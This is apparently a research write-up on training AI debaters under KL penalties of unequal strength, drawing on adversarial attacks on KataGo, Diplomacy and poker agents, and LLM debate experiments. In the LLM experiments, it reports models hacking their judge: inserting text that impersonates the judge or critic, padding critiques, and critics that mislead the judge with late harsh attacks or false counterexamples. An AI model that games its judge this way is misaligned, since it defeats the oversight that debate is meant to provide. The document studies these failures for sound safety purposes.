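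Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as one way to prevent the catastrophic case, and a win-or-lose verdict is bounded. A developer would lose this protection by rewarding debaters with a score that has no ceiling, such as the log-odds of the judge's verdict or an open-ended persuasiveness rating. The bound also has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward makes the problem worse, because nearly all the benefit can then come from rare extreme errors while the KL divergence goes to zero.

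In one simple model, a policy under a fixed KL limit can vary its true quality, how often it exploits errors and how severely it exploits them. If rewards are unbounded, its best strategy is to exploit errors more severely and let its true quality fall. With a binary verdict, each exploited error can gain at most one win, so an opponent can gain more only by exploiting errors more often, which a KL limit does restrain.

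Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched directly for token strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.03, far less than it could gain with the same divergence by favouring good ordinary outputs.

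That is reassuring about strings of gibberish, which are extremely unlikely under a language model. But a debate judge's weaknesses may also include fluent arguments that are far more likely under a debater's reference. The honest debater's guarantee can also fall without a heavy tail. In the attack game, it falls from 68% to 21% even though every win rate lies between 20% and 90%.

### Does the penalty already make the honest debater robust?

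A KL penalty plausibly protects the honest debater against errors in its reward, which would be valuable when the reward comes from a fallible judge. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising a reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary that can alter the reward within a limited set. For any alteration in the set, the policy's average altered reward is at least its original average reward minus its penalty. They also dispute earlier work which suggested that stronger regularisation might reduce robustness, and they mention learning from human preferences as an application.

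A new opponent changes the honest debater's reward for each of its moves, so the question is whether that change lies in the set. Let Δ_i be the amount by which the change lowers the reward for move i. For any policy x, the average loss minus λ_H · KL(x ‖ ρ_H) is at most

λ_H · ln Σ_i ρ_H(i) · exp(Δ_i/λ_H),

so the guarantee holds when the sum is at most 1. No single term of the sum can then exceed 1, which means that move i can lose at most λ_H · ln(1/ρ_H(i)). In the attack game at λ_H = 0.1, the rare refutation could lose up to 46 points, but the routine reply, which the reference makes 99% of the time, could lose only 0.1. A switch from plain arguments to the attack takes 70 points from the routine reply and 5 from the refutation, so it lies far outside the set.

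A stronger penalty makes the set larger, but the attack is outside it at every λ_H. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum can be at most 1 only if the average loss under the reference policy is zero or less, and the attack lowers that policy's average win rate by 69 points. Subtracting the logarithmic expression above, which comes to 70 points, extends the guarantee to cover the attack. The honest debater that trained at λ_O = 0.1 scores about 90% against plain arguments, so the extended guarantee is a 20% win rate. This is close to the 21% it actually wins, but too low to be reassuring.

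The set contains changes that hurt some moves and help others, with the reference doing better overall. At λ_H = 0.1, for example, the set allows the refutation to become 30 points worse if the routine reply becomes just over 2 points better. A judge who misjudges the relative merits of several honest arguments could plausibly make errors of this kind, and the penalty gives useful protection against them. It protects against a new opponent only if the honest debater's reference would do at least as well against that opponent as against the one in training. An opponent searching freely for weaknesses will usually look for attacks that make the reference do worse.

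## Unequally constrained players in Diplomacy, Go and poker

Games offer better evidence of what a real opponent would find than the bounds in the previous section, which only limit what an unconstrained opponent could gain against a fixed debater. Researchers have frozen strong players and trained others to beat them. In Go, this has worked against a superhuman program and several defended versions of it, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program. In Diplomacy, the least constrained players did worse than mildly constrained ones, mainly because the game rewards cooperation. Only the robot-control work below uses separate penalty strengths for the two sides of a zero-sum game, and its penalties measure departure from random behaviour.

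### Diplomacy with a human-like reference for every player

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and all submit their orders at the same time. Players need help from their neighbours to get far. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must signal cooperation through their orders, and a player that misjudges human habits will support the wrong neighbour.

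The piKL search method of Jacob and colleagues anchors every player to human-like play. Each turn, it samples up to 30 likely actions per player from a network trained to imitate human games, and a second network estimates the value of the resulting positions. The search then computes an equilibrium in which each player has a KL penalty for departing from the imitation network, and the agent plays its own strategy from that equilibrium.

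Jacob and colleagues tested several penalty strengths over 700 games each against six copies of the imitation network. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, it averaged 32.9% against 31.3% for the best unpenalised search. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

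Raising λ in piKL changes both the agent's own moves and its predictions of everyone else's, so these results don't show that an agent gains from being constrained itself. If the other six players behave like the imitation network, a search that models them that way will plan better.

Chess gives cleaner evidence that a reference can help, since it has two players and no cooperation. Standard tree search already pulls a program's moves towards those to which its network assigns high probability, and the strength of the pull is adjustable. A network trained on the games of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves without search, 54.3% with search at a moderate pull, and 52.4% with search at the weakest pull. Many settings improved both the predictions and the win rate against the raw network, so a program could play more strongly while staying close to a human reference over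 a fairly wide range of settings.

### An agent that plays freely and expects others to be anchored

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, separated the two effects of λ. Their agent, Diplodocus, draws each player's penalty strength at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 while it searches for an equilibrium. It then chooses its own move at 0.0001, except on the opening turn, when it uses stronger penalties for variety. So it plays almost freely but plans for opponents who range from nearly free to fairly human-like.

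Diplodocus had two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with penalty strengths of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High trained with 0.01 and 0.1. Two other agents are useful for comparison. BRBot trained with no penalty against six players that stayed almost exactly at the imitation policy. DORA learned by playing against itself, with no human data and no penalty.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 of these games, plus 1,000 games in a pool of other programs. An average player would score about 14%.

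| Agent | Score in pool of programs | Score against humans | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 1 point in the pool and 3 or 4 points against humans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore caution that the tournament results don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best humans. The pool results do separate Diplodocus from BRBot, by 10 points or more.

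BRBot has the weakness that the earlier analysis would predict for an honest debater whose training opponent is too constrained to adapt. It learned the best reply to one set of habits. Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents of this kind may do very well against imitation players and less well against everyone else. They also asked three expert players to review anonymised games, and one thought BRBot succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes.

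DORA, whose training opponents were as unconstrained as it was, did poorly in seven-player Diplomacy, but this is weak evidence against using unconstrained training opponents in a two-player zero-sum debate. DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. With seven players, no maximin policy protects a player from everyone else, and a program trained only against copies of itself doesn't learn how people signal alliances.

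The tournament did not measure how exploitable Diplodocus was, only how strong it was, because the human players had no chance to train against a frozen copy. One of the experts thought that Diplodocus-Low changed alliances at predictable times and that an opponent might be able to exploit this.

### Go: an adversary against a frozen program

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze its weights and trained adversaries to beat it. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They learned only from their own moves in games against KataGo, first playing early, weak versions and then stronger ones that searched further ahead.

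The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary used 14% as much training compute as KataGo and found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search. When the program examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, the adversary won 95.7% of games. Even when the unpatched KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

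Both adversaries are weak at Go and lose to human amateurs. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Like the training win rates in the invented debates, these estimates gave no warning.

KataGo had no KL penalty toward an honest or human reference policy, so its losses provide no evidence about the harm caused by an honest debater's own KL penalty (the λ_H term in the two-term bound). They are relevant to the other source of loss, a training opponent that never uses the attack. KataGo's training opponent was a copy of itself, also with no KL penalty, yet it didn't find the ring attack in more than 15,000 GPU-days. In the invented games, an unconstrained training opponent protects the honest debater because it always finds its best reply. In Go, removing the constraint was not enough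 for the training opponent to find that reply.

### Defences that hold until someone trains a new attack

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won almost no games. After further training against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of games with a variant of the same attack.

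Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with each new defender playing 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended system.

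| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by defender | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | Tricks defender into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, five months later | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |
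| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the two-stone attack took 6% as much compute as training the program it beat. The ring attack, trained separately, took less than 5% as much as its target, but it won only 4% of games when the target examined 4,096 positions per move. The defences did make attacks harder, and searching further ahead usually helped the defender.

In the nine-round experiment, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on, and the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences overall. But the defences didn't extend to small changes in the shape of the ring, which humans handle easily. The transformer also failed, so the convolutional network can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning does little to encourage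 exploration.

Later work has improved the network, but hasn't settled whether it would withstand a new attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, interleave convolutional and transformer layers. They report that this lowers the probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided. The test used recorded games by an existing adversary, and Tseng and colleagues had already shown that a network that passes such a test can still be vulnerable to an adversary that can adapt.

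Apparent robustness can also depend on how the attacker was trained. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defended agents and attacked them with 432 versions of one learned adversary, each with different training settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others. A debater that withstands a single red-team model trained with its usual settings may therefore still be vulnerable to the same model trained with different ones.

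### Poker and the price of exploiting a constrained opponent

Poker researchers have studied the opposite problem of how far a player should go in exploiting an opponent with known habits. The best response to those habits wins the most against them but can lose badly to an opponent who plays differently. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The method solves a modified game in which the opponent follows its suspected habits with a fixed probability and is otherwise free to play as well as it can, and the player doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces. In two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that the resulting strategies were much more robust than best responses and still exploited the suspected habits.

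The opponent's habits don't have to be completely fixed. A quantal opponent chooses better moves more often than worse ones, but it still makes some bad moves. Like any opponent with a KL penalty, it adapts only gradually.

The inspection game shows what a player gives up to exploit such an opponent. The opponent again has a penalty strength of 1 and a reference that hides the flaw in the first place 80% of the time. The honest debater chooses how often to check the first place, and the opponent adjusts as far as its penalty allows. These figures come from the best-reply formula.

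| Honest debater checks first place | Win rate against constrained opponent | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 40% |
| 70% | 59% | 30% |
| 80% | 61% | 20% |
| 90% | 61% | 10% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% |

Giving up the first 10 points of the guarantee gains the honest debater about 5 points against this opponent. Going from 80% to 90% gains almost nothing, and the last step loses 2 points, because by then the opponent has moved a fair share of its flaws to the second place. Yet an unpenalised honest debater that trains against this opponent ends up in the bottom row, because ordinary training treats the opponent's current policy as fixed. Even in that row, the opponent hides the flaw in the first place 60% of the time, so checking there always looks best.

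Restricted Nash response also suggests a way to train debaters. In the attack game from the previous section, suppose the training opponent is free in a fifth of debates and uses only plain arguments in the rest. The free opponent always attacks, which makes refuting worthwhile on average. An unpenalised honest debater therefore learns to refute every time, which guarantees it 80%. It would learn the same strategy even if the free opponent appeared in only one debate in twelve.

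With λ_O = 0.1 in every debate, the same honest debater guarantees itself only 23%, because the penalised opponent attacks less once refutations become more common. An unpenalised opponent in a fixed share of debates keeps attacking, but the honest debater's own penalty can cancel this benefit. With an unpenalised opponent in a fifth of debates, an honest debater with λ_H = 0.01 guarantees itself 78%, while one with λ_H = 0.1 still refutes only 2% of the time and guarantees itself 21%.

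A developer can avoid some of this by choosing a better reference. Jacob and colleagues mention earlier work by Farina and others that used a KL penalty to keep a player near an equilibrium strategy computed in advance. The penalty limits how exploitable the player becomes when it tries to take advantage of an opponent. Nobody can compute an equilibrium strategy for debate, so developers can't use the same method there.

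The players can also differ in whether they keep learning during play. In experiments by Kubicek and colleagues, a program that continued training during games of Battleship won more than 80% of the time against one that didn't. A debater that can't keep training would be at a similar disadvantage against an opponent that can train further on the question under debate.

### Freeing the training opponent gradually

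Research on robot control tests more directly how constrained a training opponent should be. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, one network learns a task such as walking while an adversary learns to disrupt it. In principle, training against a fully rational adversary in this zero-sum game produces the most robust walker, but in practice it is often unstable and can settle on poor solutions.

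Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, give each side an entropy bonus with its own strength. The adversary starts with a very large bonus, so it acts at random while its opponent learns the basic task. They then lower the bonus until the adversary is fully rational, at a pace that depends on how well its opponent is doing. On several simulated walking and navigation tasks, they report better performance and robustness than the standard method, which gives the adversary no entropy bonus.

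Both methods end with an unconstrained adversary and differ mainly in how they get there. The comparison supports leaving the training opponent unconstrained by the end of training, but suggests constraining it at first. A debate developer could do this by lowering λ_O during training. The reference would have to be an ordinary language model, because an opponent that started by producing random text would be useless.

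A schedule that lowers the penalty while the honest debater is winning could handle rare attacks badly. In the attack game, the honest debater's training win rate stays high until the attack suddenly becomes common, so the schedule would probably keep lowering the penalty until then. The penalty then has to fall much further before the honest debater learns to refute the attack, so the schedule should leave plenty of training for this last stage.

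An unconstrained adversary is a good training opponent only when the game is close to zero-sum. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), researchers rewarded an adversary for lowering its partner's score in a coin-collecting game. It learned to collect no coins, which reduced every partner's score to zero without exposing any of their weaknesses. Training with adversaries that also had to act in their own interest produced more robust players. A debate with a win-or-lose verdict avoids this problem because it is zero-sum. But if the honest debater also earned a bonus for a clear exchange, an opponent rewarded only for lowering the honest debater's total could do so by writing gibberish.

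### Exact rules and a fallible judge

KataGo lost to the ring attack through a mistake that a human could have avoided, so better training could in principle have helped. But in debate the judge can be wrong, and some attacks may beat every honest reply. Training against an unconstrained opponent would then reveal the weakness, but the honest debater could not fix it, and the developer would have to improve the judge instead.

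The passing attack is the closest thing in Go to judge hacking, because it exploited how the scoring rules treated an unfinished board. Wang and colleagues could block it with a single rule because they knew exactly how the scoring worked. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model or a person decides who won a debate, so a developer would usually learn about a weakness only after an opponent had found it.

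Exact rules also made it easy to tell when an attack had succeeded. In debate, an opponent's win is a successful attack only if the honest debater was right. Developers can therefore measure the honest debater's guaranteed win rate only on questions with known answers, and have to hope that it carries over to the harder questions debate is meant for.

An attacker also faces extra obstacles. The Go adversaries could play any number of games against KataGo's network. An adversary in debate would need similar access to both the honest debater and the judge. If the judge is human, the attacker would probably have to train against a model of that person and hope that the attack transfers. Direct transfer was poor in Go, where the ring adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs. But a Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and won more than 90%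 of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. If people can understand an attack on a debater, it might spread in the same way.

The Go experiments also suggest training the opponent from several starting points. Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone attack by starting training from an early version of the adversary, which encouraged exploration. Varying the starting point could help in debate, where both sides often start from the same language model.

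Unlike Diplomacy players, the two debaters have no reason to cooperate, but the honest debater does need the judge to understand its arguments. A debater trained without a KL penalty, against copies of itself and with a model as judge, might develop arguments that a human judge can't follow, much as DORA failed to learn how people signal alliances. A KL penalty toward a human-like reference could prevent that. The Diplomacy results suggest that a very weak one may be enough, since Diplodocus chose most of its moves at λ = 0.0001.

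## Debates between language models under unequal optimisation

Researchers have constrained debating language models unequally by giving one side more drafts to choose from, limiting one side's word count, or training only one side. None appears to have given the two debaters different KL coefficients. Their results disagree about how much freedom a critic should have. In one study, optimising the critic made almost no difference. In another, the critic disrupted training until the researchers limited its word count. In a third, the critic learned to mislead the judge, yet the proposer's answers kept improving. Much of this disagreement makes sense if we distinguish how often a critic wins from how much better correct answers do against it than wrong ones.

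### How close published methods come to separate KL penalties

The closest published settings come from methods other than debate. *CPMöbius* (2026) trains a coach and a player and lists a KL coefficient for each, but both are 0.001. Their entropy coefficients differ, at 0.01 for the coach and −0.01 for the player. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a single KL coefficient of 0.01. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which prepares models for debates among several agents, sets the KL coefficient to zero in all its experiments.

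*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) gives a reason to penalise the attacking side. In its zero-sum game, a challenger writes queries that a solver must answer. Both have a KL penalty, which the paper credits with keeping the challenger from producing meaningless adversarial text. This problem could not arise in the invented games, where the unpenalised training opponents that helped the honest debater had only meaningful arguments to choose from.

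Separate KL coefficients would be easy to try. Training software computes the penalty for each response, so it could apply one coefficient to proposals and another to critiques even if the same weights produce both. Sharing weights would make the result harder to interpret, because whatever the model learns as a critic also changes it as a proposer. Using two copies of the model would give a cleaner test but need twice the memory.

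### One penalty strength for both sides

Earlier debate training constrained both sides equally. Arnesen and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model to defend both correct and wrong answers, with a single KL coefficient, β, of 0.5. They used a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that samples two speeches for the same side and trains the model to prefer the better one. Standard DPO records only which speech was better. The modified version also uses the judge's confidence, r, to set how strong the preference should be. Apart from a small extra term for imitating the better speech, its loss is lowest when

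β · [ln(π(y₀)/ρ(y₀)) − ln(π(y₁)/ρ(y₁))] = γ · [r(y₀) − r(y₁)]

for any two speeches y₀ and y₁, where γ is a scale factor that they set to 7. This is the best-reply formula again, with a penalty strength of β/γ, or about 0.07. A coefficient of 0.5 in this method is therefore a much weaker constraint than λ = 0.5 in the invented games.

At that strength, a speech that wins 70 points more than the alternatives should become the model's usual choice if the reference model produces it more than about once in 18,000 attempts. But each round of training added only about 15,000 speeches, or 12 per question, so a speech that rare would hardly ever have come up. The small number of samples probably limited these debaters more than the penalty did.

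The trained model won 82.5% of debates against the version it started from, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an honest debater can handle attacks from a less constrained opponent. Arnesen and colleagues also tried rewarding debaters with the log-odds of the judge's confidence. This reward is unbounded, which can make a KL penalty ineffective if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. Debaters trained this way won 42% of debates against those trained on the confidence itself.

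Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, added randomness to debates between two copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with a third copy as judge. They sampled the debaters' words at a temperature of 0.8 instead of always taking the most likely word, and added noise to the judge's ratings of the debaters between rounds. With both changes, the judge picked the correct answer more often than with neither (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). This kind of smoothing is closely related to regularisation. If a player adds Gumbel noise to its payoffs and then picks the best move, its choices have the same probabilities as they would with an entropy bonus. Because both debaters received the same treatment, the experiment does not test the effect of smoothing one debater more than the other.

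### What best-of-n costs in KL

Best-of-n lets an experimenter optimise each debater by a different amount without any training, and it is possible to express that amount in nats. Rank all the reference's outputs by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given output. Drawing n outputs and keeping the best multiplies that output's probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor under the new policy is the divergence,

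ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 2.0 for n = 20. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this expression as an upper bound. It is exact if no two outputs tie and each is individually very unlikely. Otherwise the true divergence is smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows cases in which it levels off as n grows. For example, if the reference makes the best critique half the time, always making it costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts the critic takes.

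If the judge's scores for a critic's drafts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 produces the same divergence as a KL penalty with λ_C ≈ 0.09. If the scores all lie between 0.4 and 0.5, the matching λ_C is about 0.009. These values differ because best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the drafts, while the effect of a KL penalty also depends on the size of the score differences. When the judge gives all critiques nearly the same score, best-of-10 still moves the critic 1.4 nats from its reference, but a critic with a moderate KL penalty would barely move. A fixed n therefore corresponds to different penalty strengths on different questions.

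### Optimising the proposer and the critic separately

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n to vary the optimisation of each side independently. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged each exchange by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's win rate was the probability the judge gave to "yes".

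The calculation first finds each solution's win rate, which is the judge's average score when the critic picks the best of m drafts. The proposer then picks whichever of n solutions has the highest win rate. The pool stays the same for every n and m, so testing a new combination requires no further model calls. Generating the pool took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500 per question.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F (formal proofs in the Lean language) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles on grids). The experimenters chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly more than 5% and at most 60% of the time.

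Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems it raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking. Adding an unoptimised critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on the programming problems and the proofs. Using the best of ten drafts from that critic made almost no further difference in any of the three domains. A rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs, and optimising it also made little difference.

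Arcadia Alignment measured accuracy on the programming problems for every combination of proposer and critic optimisation. Without a rebuttal, optimising the critic more seemed to have no benefit or to reduce accuracy slightly. With a rebuttal, it appeared to help a little when the proposer was also strongly optimised, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out no effect. The uncertainty grows with m, the critic's level of optimisation, because a heavily optimised critic relies on only a few critiques from the pool.

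These averages combine questions with different results. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critiques more often included a numerical counterexample. It reduced accuracy on another problem, where even the most optimised critic failed to find one.

In one of the successful attacks, the critique reached the right verdict through wrong arithmetic. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique left the solution with a 59% win rate, and a stronger one reduced it to zero by testing a centre with two neighbours. The solution's formula gives 6 steps for that case, and the stronger critique gave the true answer as 4. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more on average. The solution was wrong, but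 a judge that accepts this false counterexample might also accept one against a correct solution.

A follow-up comment on the post compares averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, which measures each solution more precisely, with picking the most damaging critique. Averaging helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one helped little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. An unoptimised critic in Arcadia Alignment's procedure already gets the benefit of averaging. In reinforcement learning, a proposal might face only one critique, so an unoptimised critic could be less useful.

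On many questions, even a critic that always recognised its best draft would gain little from writing ten. Ten drafts raise its chance of finding a flaw by 70 percentage points if its reference model finds the flaw about 23% of the time, but by only 5 points if that rate is 95% and 1 point if it is 0.1%. Critics in this experiment also had no hidden reasoning, so they often worked through several false objections in public before finding a real flaw. Arcadia Alignment suggests that this made the judge suspicious of the real objection.

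The lack of a clear effect on 28 questions doesn't rule out a modest one, though the general pattern held in a second set of 30 randomly chosen questions and with other debaters and judges. Another limitation is that the judge gave a one-word answer, whereas a judge used in training would probably reason first. When the experimenters let the judge reason on the programming problems, their conclusions about optimising critics and rebuttals stayed the same. Best-of-n also treats each question separately, so it can't show whether training would produce a trick that works on the judge on every question.

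An experimenter could use the same pools to simulate unequal KL penalties by replacing ranks with weights of exp(−score/λ_C) for each critique and exp(win rate/λ_P) for each solution, as in the formulas for a critic that reads the proposal first. This would need no new model calls, although a pool of 50 critiques can't represent a divergence above ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

### A word limit on the critic

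The clearest evidence for constraining only the critic comes from a Google DeepMind experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. The experiment trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played both proposer and critic, and in both roles it could reason at any length, hidden from the judge. The proposer's reward was the share of eight judge samples that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The correct answers were used only to measure the results, not for training.

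In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore asked critics to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty proportional to any excess. They did not limit the proposer's solution.

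All three limits worked about equally well. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on the judge's verdict without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak as the model learned to fool the judge. One trick was to insert text impersonating the judge or the critic, which the model did about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With a word-limited critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones for much longer. This stability is probably more valuable than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, since a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

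The size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic, but only one run on true answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics treat several attempts at the same question as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The proposer and critic also tested each other only during training. When the researchers paired checkpoints from slightly different stages, the critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through and the proposer at about 40%. These pairings don't show how the final proposer would do against a new critic trained to beat it.

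Limiting the critic may leave it without room to explain a subtle error, and the judge may then accept a wrong answer that a longer critique would have exposed. Longer critiques might not solve this, though. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on a fixed set of solutions and rewarded it for correct verdicts. It learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong reasonably well, but when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too resistant to changing its verdict.

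### How a word limit differs from a KL penalty

Like a KL penalty on the critic, a word limit weakens one side and leaves the other free. Here it was also a gradual penalty rather than a strict rule. But it depends only on length, whereas a KL penalty depends on how far the critic moves from its original behaviour. A fabricated quotation that fits within 100 words therefore incurs no penalty, however unlikely the original model was to write it, while a sound 300-word proof of an error is penalised even if the original model would often have written it.

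A length constraint and a KL constraint can also conflict. If the reference writes critiques under 100 words only one time in a hundred, a critic that always does so has a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the reference. Asking for short critiques in the prompt, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces this conflict because the reference sees the same prompt.

An invented example suggests why limits of 50, 100 and 150 words could give similar results while having no limit was disastrous. Against a short critique, a correct answer wins 80% of debates and a wrong one wins 30%. Each 100 words of padding in the critique lowers either answer's win rate by 10 percentage points, down to a minimum of zero. The proposer has a penalty strength of 0.2 and a reference model that gives correct and wrong answers equally often.

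| Padding in the critique | Correct answer wins | Wrong answer wins | Proposer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 92% |
| 200 words | 60% | 10% | 92% |
| 400 words | 40% | 0% | 88% |
| 600 words | 20% | 0% | 73% |
| 800 words | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The proposer gets worse only once the critic wins every debate, because a wrong answer then does no worse than a right one. A word limit therefore doesn't have to be precise, as long as it stops the critic from winning every time.

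A KL penalty on the critic could do worse than no constraint. Suppose the critic can write either a short critique or one with 800 words of padding, and its reference policy pads 1% of the time. Padding raises the critic's win rate by 80 percentage points against a correct answer and by 30 against a wrong one. At λ_C = 0.1, the critic therefore pads 97% of its critiques of correct answers but only 17% of its critiques of wrong ones. Correct answers then win 3% of debates and wrong answers win 25%, so the proposer learns to be correct only 25% of the time. At λ_C = 0.25, the critic pads much less and the proposer is correct 85% of the time.

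This happens because a penalised critic departs from its reference most where it gains most, and it has more to gain when the answer is correct. A word limit, by contrast, applies equally to every critique. The example may help to explain why accuracy collapsed in the runs without a word limit. If the critic had won every debate regardless of the answer, the proposer's reward would have favoured neither correct nor incorrect answers. Falling accuracy suggests either that the critic was at some point more effective against correct answers or that training the critic damaged the weights it shared with the proposer.

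### Critics that mislead the judge while the proposer improves

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did learn to fool the judge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed and criticised solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged them. In debates with a rebuttal and a closing critique, the critic learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emphatic language. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the closing critique, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject many more correct proposals.

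The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, and ended between the accuracy of a model trained on the judge's verdict with no critic and that of a model trained on the true answers. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the critic learned the tactic more slowly and the training methods gave similar accuracy. The published curves come from a single random seed, so the methods could rank differently in a repeat.

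The proposer could improve while losing more often because training compared each proposal only with other proposals for the same problem. Suppose that the critic's denunciations reduce the win rate of correct proposals from 90% to 30% and that of wrong ones from 40% to 5%. Being correct still raises the win rate by 25 percentage points, down from 50. An unpenalised proposer would keep moving towards correct answers at about half the speed, while one with a KL penalty of λ_P = 0.2 and a reference policy that is correct half the time would settle at 78% correct instead of 92%.

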